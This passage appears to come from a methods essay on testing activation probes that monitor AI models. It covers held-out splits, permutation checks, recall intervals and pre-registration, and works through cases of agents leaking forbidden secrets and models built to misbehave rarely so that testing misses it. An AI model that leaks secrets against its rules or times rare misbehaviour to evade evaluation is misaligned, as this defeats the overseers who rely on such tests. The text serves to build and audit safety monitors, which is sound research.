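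Leaks tended to come in early rounds, so a detector could have scored well by treating every early output as risky. To prevent this, Raghav compared each leaking output only with outputs from the same scenario and round. On gpt-oss-20b, which reasons privately before it answers, another probe read the reasoning tokens. The table gives AUROCs.

| Test | Qwen3-32B, input probe | gpt-oss-20b, input probe | gpt-oss-20b, reasoning probe |
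|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out scenario | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| Cross-validation with scenarios mixed | 0.93 | 0.88 | – |
| New episodes in familiar scenarios | 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.91 |

Holding out a scenario caused no visible loss compared with mixing scenarios across folds. Mixed folds may have made the familiar scenarios look slightly worse, because outputs compared with each other could be scored by different probes. The six scenarios also shared one task template, similar rules and random strings as secrets, so a real deployment would probably differ more from the fitting data than the held-out scenario did.

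Raghav measured recall on the new episodes, setting each probe's threshold to flag 5% of outputs in earlier episodes where nobody asked for the secret. The Qwen probe caught 31 of 38 leaks (82%) and flagged 5.5% of outputs in episodes where the agent was asked but never leaked. The reasoning probe on gpt-oss-20b caught 14 of 26 (54%) and flagged 2.4%. These recalls apply only to new episodes in familiar scenarios. An earlier version of the study had already scored the same episodes, although Raghav did not use them to fit the probes or set these thresholds.

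The average false alarm rate hid large differences between scenarios. At the same threshold, the Qwen probe flagged 1.9% of outputs from agents that never leaked a reserve price and 14.3% from agents that never leaked an integration code. These differences were not visible in AUROC, which was between 0.96 and 0.98 in every scenario tested.

Raghav's results also show why the threshold should be set on data that the probe was not fitted on. An operator who wants to halt an agent after any alarm needs false alarms to occur in few episodes. Raghav aimed for about 5%, but a threshold set on the training episodes gave alarms in 29% of the new episodes without a leak.

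The result of a held-out test can depend heavily on how much data the builder leaves out. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) compares leaving out one dataset with leaving out a whole category, using probes on Llama-3.1-8B.

| Prompts | Accuracy, one dataset left out | Accuracy, whole category left out |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 71.1% | 44.6% |
| Attempts to get around safety training | 70.8% | 69.8% |
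| Instructions hidden in other material | 62.3% | 61.6% |
| Harmless prompts | 94.2% | 90.5% |

The harmful requests came from AdvBench and HarmBench, which produce similar activations. When the test left out only one, the probe could still learn from the other. Recall, which equals accuracy on these two datasets, fell by 26.5 points when the test left out both. But related training data did not always help. On one dataset of hidden instructions, accuracy rose by 9.9 points when the test also left out the related datasets.

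Accuracy on one new dataset is a poor predictor of accuracy on another. When *Latent Undertow* left out each of its 29 datasets in turn, accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.25 to 0.30 between datasets, compared with about 0.01 between the folds of ordinary five-fold cross-validation. If the 29 datasets were independent samples of the data a detector might encounter, even their average accuracy would have a standard error of about five percentage points.

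A dataset that contains only harmful prompts can't provide a false positive rate. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026), which also refits its probes for each dataset left out, therefore scores all nine of its malicious collections against a shared pool of harmless prompts. This makes the results easier to compare, but probes can still use style or topic as a shortcut.

### Running the pipeline on meaningless data

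The permutation test described earlier, which reruns the whole pipeline on shuffled labels, can also reveal a step that leaks labels into a held-out test. Replacing the activations with random numbers can do the same. If the held-out score stays clearly above chance, the procedure has an error. In a constructed example from Baygin and colleagues, with 60 random labels and 10,000 columns of noise, a pipeline that chooses columns before cross-validation reaches 93.3% accuracy, compared with 51.7% for one that chooses them within each training fold.

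Noise can create a large apparent separation between classes even without a search. Hai and Li simulated 300 examples with 768 dimensions and no difference between the classes. They measured a separation of 3.24 when they used all the data at once, and 0.50 when they combined estimates from two separate halves.

When all responses to a prompt share a label, the builder should shuffle labels between prompts, so that all responses to a prompt still share a label. If responses to the same prompt are in both the training and test data, a probe that recognises prompts will then score above chance, which exposes the faulty split. Shuffling the labels of individual responses would hide this error.

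The shuffled runs also give an estimate of the probability of scoring at least as well as the real run by chance. If 12 of 999 shuffled runs match or beat the real score, the estimate is $(12+1)/(999+1)$, or 1.3%.

Cross-validated scores need this kind of calibration because they vary more by chance than the usual formula predicts. The standard deviation $\sigma$ given earlier for a useless trait assumes that the scores don't depend on the labels being tested, but in cross-validation each prompt's label helps train the probes that score other prompts. Hai and Li ran their full pipeline on noise, 1,000 times for most of the settings they tried, and found that the standard deviation of AUROC was 1.17 to 1.31 times $\sigma$.

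They then counted how often a test meant to be wrong 5% of the time would declare a useless probe better than chance.

| Standard deviation used in the test | Useless probes declared better than chance |
|---|---|
| $\sigma/\sqrt{5}$, treating five repeated splits as independent | 22–32% |
| $\sigma$ | 7–11% |
| $1.4\sigma$ | 2–4% |

With 50 true and 50 harmless prompts, $\sigma$ is 0.058. A probe would need an AUROC above 0.595 to pass the uncorrected test and 0.634 to pass the corrected one. A probe with an AUROC of 0.61 would pass only the uncorrected test.

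The factor of 1.4 suits the pipeline that Hai and Li used, and other builders should measure their own. It failed even in one of Hai and Li's settings, where the corrected test was wrong 12% of the time. In that setting, they deliberately drew more sentences than their pool contained, creating duplicates.

Even a pipeline that passes these checks may have learned a shortcut.

### How precise a recall figure is

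Recall depends only on the true cases in the test, and there are often few of them. Suppose a detector catches 15 of 20. Its measured recall is 75%, but a 95% confidence interval runs from about 53% to 89%. This is the Wilson interval, which for a measured recall $p$ on $n$ cases is

$$\frac{p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}},$$

with $z=1.96$ for 95% confidence.

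| Cases caught | Measured recall | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 15 of 20 | 75% | 53–89% |
| 75 of 100 | 75% | 66–82% |
| 750 of 1,000 | 75% | 72–78% |
| 20 of 20 | 100% | 84–100% |

The formula assumes that the cases are independent. If the 20 cases were four responses to each of five prompts, with a correlation of 0.5 between responses to the same prompt, they would provide only as much information as eight independent cases. Using eight in the formula widens the interval to roughly 41–93%.

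Raghav gives recall intervals of 67–91% where the probe caught 31 of 38 leaks and 35–71% where it caught 14 of 26. For AUROC, Raghav used a bootstrap, which repeatedly samples the test data with replacement and recalculates the score. Each draw took whole groups of related episodes, so the interval reflected the number of groups instead of the number of outputs.

The spread between cross-validation folds can't replace such an interval, because the folds share most of their training data. A builder should also report the number of positive cases behind every score. Baygin and colleagues describe a constructed test set of 18 observations, only one of them positive, on which a classifier reaches 94.4% accuracy. With one positive case, its measured recall can only be 0% or 100%.

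### Using a test set more than once

The score on a test set becomes more in-sample each time the builder uses its results to guide further work, even if no probe is ever fit on it. For example, the builder might keep a layer because it scored well on the test set, drop a trait that scored badly, or read the missed prompts and write similar ones for training.

Even comparing finished detectors on the held-out test tends to overstate the recall of the best one. Suppose a builder tests ten versions, each with a true recall of 75%, on the same 100 true cases. If the chance errors in their measured recall have a correlation of 0.8, the best version will show a recall of about 78% on average. If the errors are unrelated, it will show about 82%. The builder would see a gain of 3 to 7 points that comes only from chance, since all ten versions are equally good.

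Raghav's stricter threshold for halting an agent has the same problem because Raghav chose it using the episodes on which it was tested. It caught 10 of 38 leaking episodes and raised alarms in 2 of 51 episodes without a leak. This result describes the trade-off available on this data, but it probably overstates how well a threshold chosen beforehand would do, and Raghav labels it accordingly.

Limiting the builder's access to the test makes it harder to adapt the detector to it. Someone else keeps the prompts and labels, runs each submitted detector, and returns only its recall and false positive rate. The builder can't study the missed prompts, and a cap on submissions limits how many versions the builder can compare. Rounding the scores, or returning only a pass or fail, gives the builder less information to adapt to. The builder still needs separate validation data for everyday choices.

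The strictest form of held-out test is a lockbox, a test set that the builder uses only once, after finalizing the pipeline and threshold. Baygin and colleagues say that if the builder changes the detector because of the result, the lockbox has become development data and the builder needs a new one.

### Situations the test does not contain

A held-out test can't measure recall on kinds of cases it leaves out. Suppose a detector has 75% recall on the tested kinds, but one in five future cases will be of an untested kind. Overall recall could then be anywhere from 60%, if the detector misses all of those cases, to 80%, if it catches them all. Adding more test prompts of the tested kinds would make the 75% estimate more precise but wouldn't narrow this range.

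Leaving out one scenario at a time gives little evidence about new scenarios when there are only a few to leave out. Suppose a detector passes in all six scenarios, and the six are a random sample of those it will face. It could still fail in nearly 40% of scenarios, since a detector that works in 61% of them has a 5% chance of passing all six. If the builder wrote all six from one template, this estimate applies only to scenarios like the template.

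A situation missing from the test can change what the detector's score appears to mean. In Raghav's original episodes, the rule forbade every disclosure, so the test couldn't distinguish a probe for rule-breaking from a probe for any disclosure. Raghav then created episodes in which the first agent was allowed to share the secret. Immediately after that agent read the file containing the secret, the probe flagged 97% to 100% of permitted disclosures and 98% of forbidden ones. At other times, it flagged 61% of forbidden disclosures, and 33% of permitted ones when the second agent asked at once.

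An operator who allowed some sharing would therefore get many false alarms that the original test could not count. Neither set of episodes included leaks in which the agent rewords or encodes the secret, so the probe's recall on those leaks is unknown.

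## Pre-registration and locked test sets

A locked test set stops a builder from fitting the detector to the test, but the builder can still change how they interpret the result. Suppose a frozen detector catches 100 of 200 deceptive answers in its only run, a recall of 50%. The builder reads the misses, decides that 25 of them are too ambiguous to count, and reports 100 out of 175, or 57%.

The builder could also move the threshold, drop a scenario that went badly, report AUROC instead of recall, or decide that 50% was a good result. If five such changes each had an independent 5% chance of making a useless detector look successful, at least one would do so 23% of the time.

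The choice of measure can make a weak result look strong. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from social media. A model that predicts whether a post will get at least ten reposts can be right nearly 100% of the time, because so few posts reach ten. A model that predicts the number of reposts explains only about 35% of the variation in that number.

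Pre-registration means writing down the detector, the exclusions, the measure and the pass mark in a dated record before seeing the test data. The builder can still depart from the plan, but readers can compare it with the published result and see where.

### From medical trials to machine learning

Medical researchers set up the first trial registries in the 1960s, mainly to help recruit participants. *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux, 2023) traces modern pre-registration to parapsychology. In 1974 Martin Johnson, an editor of the new *European Journal of Parapsychology*, introduced a policy that experimenters should set out their problem, hypotheses and design before starting. The World Medical Association's Declaration of Helsinki now requires researchers to register every clinical study in a public database before recruiting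 the first participant. Pre-registration is also widely used in psychology and economics.

Machine learning researchers took up pre-registration late, holding workshops on it at large conferences in 2019 and 2021. *Preregistering NLP Research* (van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer, 2021) proposes pre-registration questions for different kinds of language study and argues for registered reports, in which reviewers judge a plan before any results exist. Two years later, Søgaard and colleagues saw little sign that the workshops had changed practice.

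Pre-registration is difficult in language research partly because there is often no clear deadline for it. In a clinical trial, the deadline is just before the first patient receives treatment. Language researchers often work with public datasets that they and others have already studied, so it is harder to say when they first saw the data.

### An example registration

Hofman and colleagues propose a two-part form. Researchers complete part A before training anything and part B after training but before testing. In between, they can try as many models as they like. The invented registration below adapts the form to a template detector.

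| Part | Item | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| A | Question | Does a template of five emotion traits catch deceptive answers to new prompts from this source? |
| A | True case | An answer that two reviewers label deceptive without seeing its score; a third settles disagreements |
| A | Building data | 400 prompts for choosing the traits and layer; 1,000 other harmless prompts for the threshold |
| A | Locked test | 200 deceptive and 2,000 harmless answers, each to a different prompt |
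| A | Exclusions | None after labelling |
| A | Measures | Recall and false positive rate at the frozen threshold |
| A | Comparison | A word-counting classifier with the same text and the same target false positive rate |
| A | Pass | At least 114 true cases flagged, at most 40 false alarms, and higher recall than the classifier, with a 95% interval for the difference that excludes zero |
| A | Failure | Any other result; a revised detector needs a new locked test |
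| B | Detector | Fear, guilt, shame, nervousness and pride, equally weighted; layer 20; average over the answer's tokens |
| B | Threshold | 3.42, the tenth-highest score among the 1,000 harmless prompts |
| B | Contact with the test | The builder has not read the test prompts or seen any scores |
| B | Changes since part A | Removed 12 duplicate prompts from the building data |

The pass mark of 114 detections is the smallest count for which the lower end of the Wilson interval reaches 50%. A detector with a true recall of 50% would pass only about 3% of the time, one with 60% about 83% of the time, and one with 65% about 99% of the time. The builder can calculate these probabilities before the test and collect more true cases if a good detector would fail too often.

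The failure entry matters as much as the pass mark because, without it, a builder whose detector caught 105 of the 200 positives could call that 52% recall promising and keep using the same test set.

Filling in such a form precisely is harder than it looks. Hofman and colleagues watched six PhD students use theirs to plan a model that would predict depression from a survey of teenagers. Several needed reminders to commit to their variables or to say how they would transform the data. One student considered listing two ways of filling in missing values. Another wanted to register both a classification and a regression, which would be acceptable only with a rule for choosing between them or a promise to report both. The researchers running the sessions caught these gaps, but they might go unnoticed when someone fills in the form online.

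### A text baseline that was too good

One researcher built a probe to detect models that misbehave on purpose but so rarely that testing is unlikely to catch them. To misbehave once in a thousand times, a model needs a way to choose when. The study's prompts gave the model a method for this, such as converting characters to their numeric codes, doing some arithmetic and comparing the result with a cutoff.

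Before running anything, the researcher set a rejection threshold of 0.75 AUROC for a classifier that only counted words in the prompts. A higher score would mean that wording alone separated the two groups too well. The classifier scored 0.90, largely because of words such as "hex", "ascii" and "divide", which the researcher had added to keep the models on task.

The probe reached an AUROC of 0.94 on held-out runs, with 0.97 on coding tasks and 0.83 on email tasks. The email score is below the word counter's 0.90, so it gives no reason to think that the probe detects more than wording. The two scores are not quite comparable, though, because the word counter's covers both kinds of task and comes from prompts alone, while the probe also used the models' outputs.

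Because the mark was already set, the researcher couldn't decide afterwards that 0.90 was tolerable and present the 0.94 without a warning. But the researcher still fitted the probe to the rejected data. A stricter registration would have included steps to follow after a rejection, such as rewriting the prompts and repeating the word count before fitting any probe.

The mark also could not show what the probe had learned. The researcher never tested the probe on models that carry out the procedure without writing down the steps. In one of the 25 pairs of prompts, the probe scored the ordinary prompt higher than the rare-action prompt, which is a bad sign because the ordinary prompt spelled out a calculation and the rare-action prompt only hinted at one.

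### Predictions about what models encode

Another researcher used probes to test the theory that a small transformer's activations contain a fact about its input if, and only if, the model needs that fact to predict the next token. The project covered seven kinds of data, including board games, music and flight records. For two of them, the researcher published numerical predictions in a code repository before training the models.

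The first prediction was about mazes. To predict the next step of a path, a model needs the current square and the goal but not the starting square. The researcher therefore predicted that a probe's accuracy at recovering the starting square would be at most 0.10 higher on a trained model than on an untrained one. The accuracies were 0.20 on the trained model and 0.05 on the untrained one, so the gap of 0.15 exceeded the predicted limit.

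The researcher then weakened the theory to allow models to carry some input tokens forward whether or not they are useful. For web server request logs, the new version predicted that a probe could recover the size of the first request but not a running count of large responses. The probe recovered the size of the first request as predicted, with a gap of 0.17, but it also recovered the running count, with a gap of 0.29, or 0.22 after correcting for position in the sequence.

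A gap of 0.15 is small, and without a written limit the researcher might have called the starting square "barely encoded" and kept the original theory. Because the gap exceeded the written limit of 0.10, the researcher had to revise the theory. But the record is not evidence that 0.10 was the right boundary between present and absent, and the researcher devised the correction for position only after seeing the result.

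The revised theory has one successful prediction, not the two successes the researcher counts. The maze result suggested the revision, so it can't also confirm it. The researcher gives the theory only about a 40% chance of surviving the next serious test.

### A locked test opened once

*Before the Choice*, by Sion Israel Sion, is the most thorough of the three cases. It tests whether Gemma-4-31B's activations, recorded just before the model chooses between two routes, reveal where the rejected route would have led. The prompt described the routes as chains of labelled states, and the probe had to pick the second state on the rejected route from six candidates. It scored a point only if it was right in both of two related versions of the task, which independent guessing would achieve 2.8% of the time.

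The probe already did badly on the development data, scoring 0.030 against 0.156 for a baseline that used a few features of the text and the model's choice. The protocol ruled out changing the layer or the score in response. Sion froze the protocol, the evaluation code and 16 fitted predictors, then opened the locked test once.

The protocol also required a verdict of "insufficient" if the test had fewer than 180 usable pairs or fewer than 100 independent families of tasks. It had 293 pairs from 200 families. To pass, the probe had to beat all four baselines, with the whole 95% interval for each difference above zero.

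| Baseline | Baseline's score | Probe's score minus baseline's (95% interval) | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the prompt's token embeddings | 0.000 | +0.020 (0.007 to 0.038) | Yes |
| Probes trained on shuffled targets | 0.020 | 0.000 (−0.021 to 0.020) | No |
| Text features and the model's choice | 0.195 | −0.174 (−0.220 to −0.129) | No |
| Eliminating the other states | about 0.020 | +0.001 (−0.016 to 0.020) | No |

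The verdict on the first hypothesis (H1) was "NOT MET". If Sion had been free to pick a baseline afterwards, Sion could have used the first row to claim that the probe does significantly better than the prompt.

The result applies only to this probe, not to everything the model represents. When Sion later explored the development data, the same type of probe couldn't reliably identify even states named in the prompt. Its failure on the rejected route is therefore weak evidence that the model hadn't represented that route. Sion treated the locked test as used up and did not try improved probes on it.

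A rule planned in advance can still be wrong. In a follow-up experiment, the planned rule was based on the assumption that a probe with no information would get both versions of a task right 25% of the time. But the correct answer switched between the two versions, so a probe that always switched its guess would get both right half the time. In simulations, such a probe passed every time. Sion replaced the rule before recording the activations, and useless probes passed the new one in about 2% of simulations.

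The follow-up also tested whether the probe could detect something known to be present. On the first attempt it scored 0.399, below the plan's minimum of 0.80, so Sion classed the probe's chance-level result on the rejected route as inconclusive instead of negative.

### Plans written after a first look

Søgaard and colleagues present their arguments as a dialogue between a supporter and a sceptic of pre-registration. The sceptic imagines the Greek physician Hippocrates studying ten soldiers with brain injuries. Hippocrates could examine all ten, see which of his two hypotheses fits, and register only that one. The registered hypothesis would then look like a prediction, and readers would not learn that the other had failed.

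The supporter replies that researchers should register before collecting the data. That helps only if readers can trust the date. The maze predictions relied on a commit, a saved version of a file in a code repository. A commit's date comes from the author's computer, and the author can change it. *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence* (2026) describes a stronger arrangement, in which the team registered the first part of its plan on OSF, an independent website, before a pilot, and the second part before the main test. OSF supplied both dates, and the team's code recorded the address of each registration before querying any model.

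A hash, a short code computed from a file's contents, lets readers check that nobody has edited the plan since it was registered. It doesn't show what the researchers had already seen when they wrote the plan, so readers depend on them to disclose that. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) calls pre-registration "a claim about ordering" and lists the places where the order was imperfect. Before registering, the team had collected five of the claims it meant to audit but had not run any calculations on them. The team also excluded all 99 results for two pairs of models from its headline figures because it had looked at some of them early.

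An amendment to a pre-registration can be legitimate if researchers write it before seeing the results. In *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026), the team found a flaw in its scoring while working on other tests. It wrote a dated amendment to a third test before reading any of that test's answers or scores, and kept the original measures alongside the new ones.

Researchers may also fail to carry out what they registered. The plan for *IatroBench* (2026), a test of whether language models withhold medical information, included checking its automatic scoring against physicians and revising the scoring prompt if agreement was too low. The team never ran the check because the physicians had reviewed responses scored by a different method, and only seven of those also had scores from the method being checked. The paper discloses this in a table that compares each registered analysis with the one the team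 ran.

*Can a search hold its own bar?* (2026) relies less on memory. Automated tests check that the frozen settings have not changed, and the team audited each stage before starting the next.

### Exploration and fresh test sets

Researchers often don't know what they are looking for. The sceptic in Søgaard and colleagues' dialogue points to a study that found a language model could transfer what it had learned between languages, most effectively when they had similar structure. The researchers could hardly have listed those findings in advance. If journals reward registered work, students may also learn to prefer safe hypotheses to interesting ones.

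Supporters of pre-registration answer that exploratory work only needs to be labelled, not registered. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026), which uses probes to study how models do arithmetic, labels every analysis as pre-registered, exploratory, or a later idea for which the team wrote down how it would interpret the result before seeing it. The paper reports one registered gain of 6.4 percentage points as "unclear" because it fell short of the planned 8.25.

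Exploration and testing rarely conflict for a detector. The builder can try any number of traits and layers on the data used to build the detector, because the restrictions apply only once testing starts.

There is a good argument against requiring registration when true cases are easy to produce, since a builder who can write 200 new prompts in an afternoon can repeat the test if someone doubts the first result. The supporter in Søgaard and colleagues' paper even counts it as a benefit if registration pushes researchers to create new test sets. But a builder who runs five fresh tests and publishes the best has the same problem as one who tries five analyses on a single test. Some true cases also can't be produced on demand. A language model can generate requests for help with a cyberattack in bulk, but natural examples of a model deceiving someone without instructions are scarce, and a builder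 may have only one chance to test on them.

### Do registered tests report smaller effects?

*Strangers to Themselves* (2026), a study of what language models report about themselves, gives results for both development and test data. The team recorded 13 expected outcomes after its last run on the development data, then scored the test data once. Nine of the 13 held exactly as written. One advantage fell from 0.22 on the development data to −0.01 on the test data, with a 95% interval from −0.11 to 0.09. Another effect, which the team expected to be concentrated in two benchmarks, fell from 0.21 to −0.11 on one and from 0.17 to 0.03 on the other.

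Much of that drop would have appeared on any new data. The registration made the team report four failures as failures, but the numbers can't show how the team would have described them without the registration.

Testing directly whether pre-registration helps would require comparing registered and unregistered studies of the same kind. Søgaard and colleagues cite a 2019 experimental economics paper by Strømland as showing that more pre-registration leads to better estimates of effect sizes. The improvement may be smaller for probe studies, partly because most of them already use held-out data. Hofman and colleagues report that several of their six students might have produced biased estimates without the pre-registration form. This is encouraging, but the evidence comes from a few people doing a practice exercise.

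### Errors that a registered test keeps

Pre-registration protects against choices made after seeing the result, but it doesn't correct a test that was flawed from the start, and it can make such a test look more trustworthy than it is.

The invented detector with 61% recall on new prompts of the same kind and 20% on a new dataset would probably pass the example registration above, which requires catching 114 of 200 cases on prompts from the original source. But it would miss four in five cases for an operator whose users' prompts resemble the new dataset. The detector that learned "keep the client happy" would pass even more easily, although it missed most of another writer's deceptive prompts.

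Pre-registering the plan and locking the test set also don't correct wrong labels. If 20 of the 200 cases labelled deceptive were really honest, a detector with a true recall of 75% would have a measured recall of about 68%. If the labelling mistakes were less random, the measured recall could be too high instead. The label review by Hopkins and colleagues suggests that errors on this scale are realistic.

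Even a sound, frozen comparison can leave the cause of its result uncertain, as the pooling experiment on Apollo's responses did.

The builder can deal with some of this in part A by adding a second locked test with its own pass mark. The prompts for this test would come from a different writer or source, and reviewers would label them without knowing which phrases or topics the building data contained.
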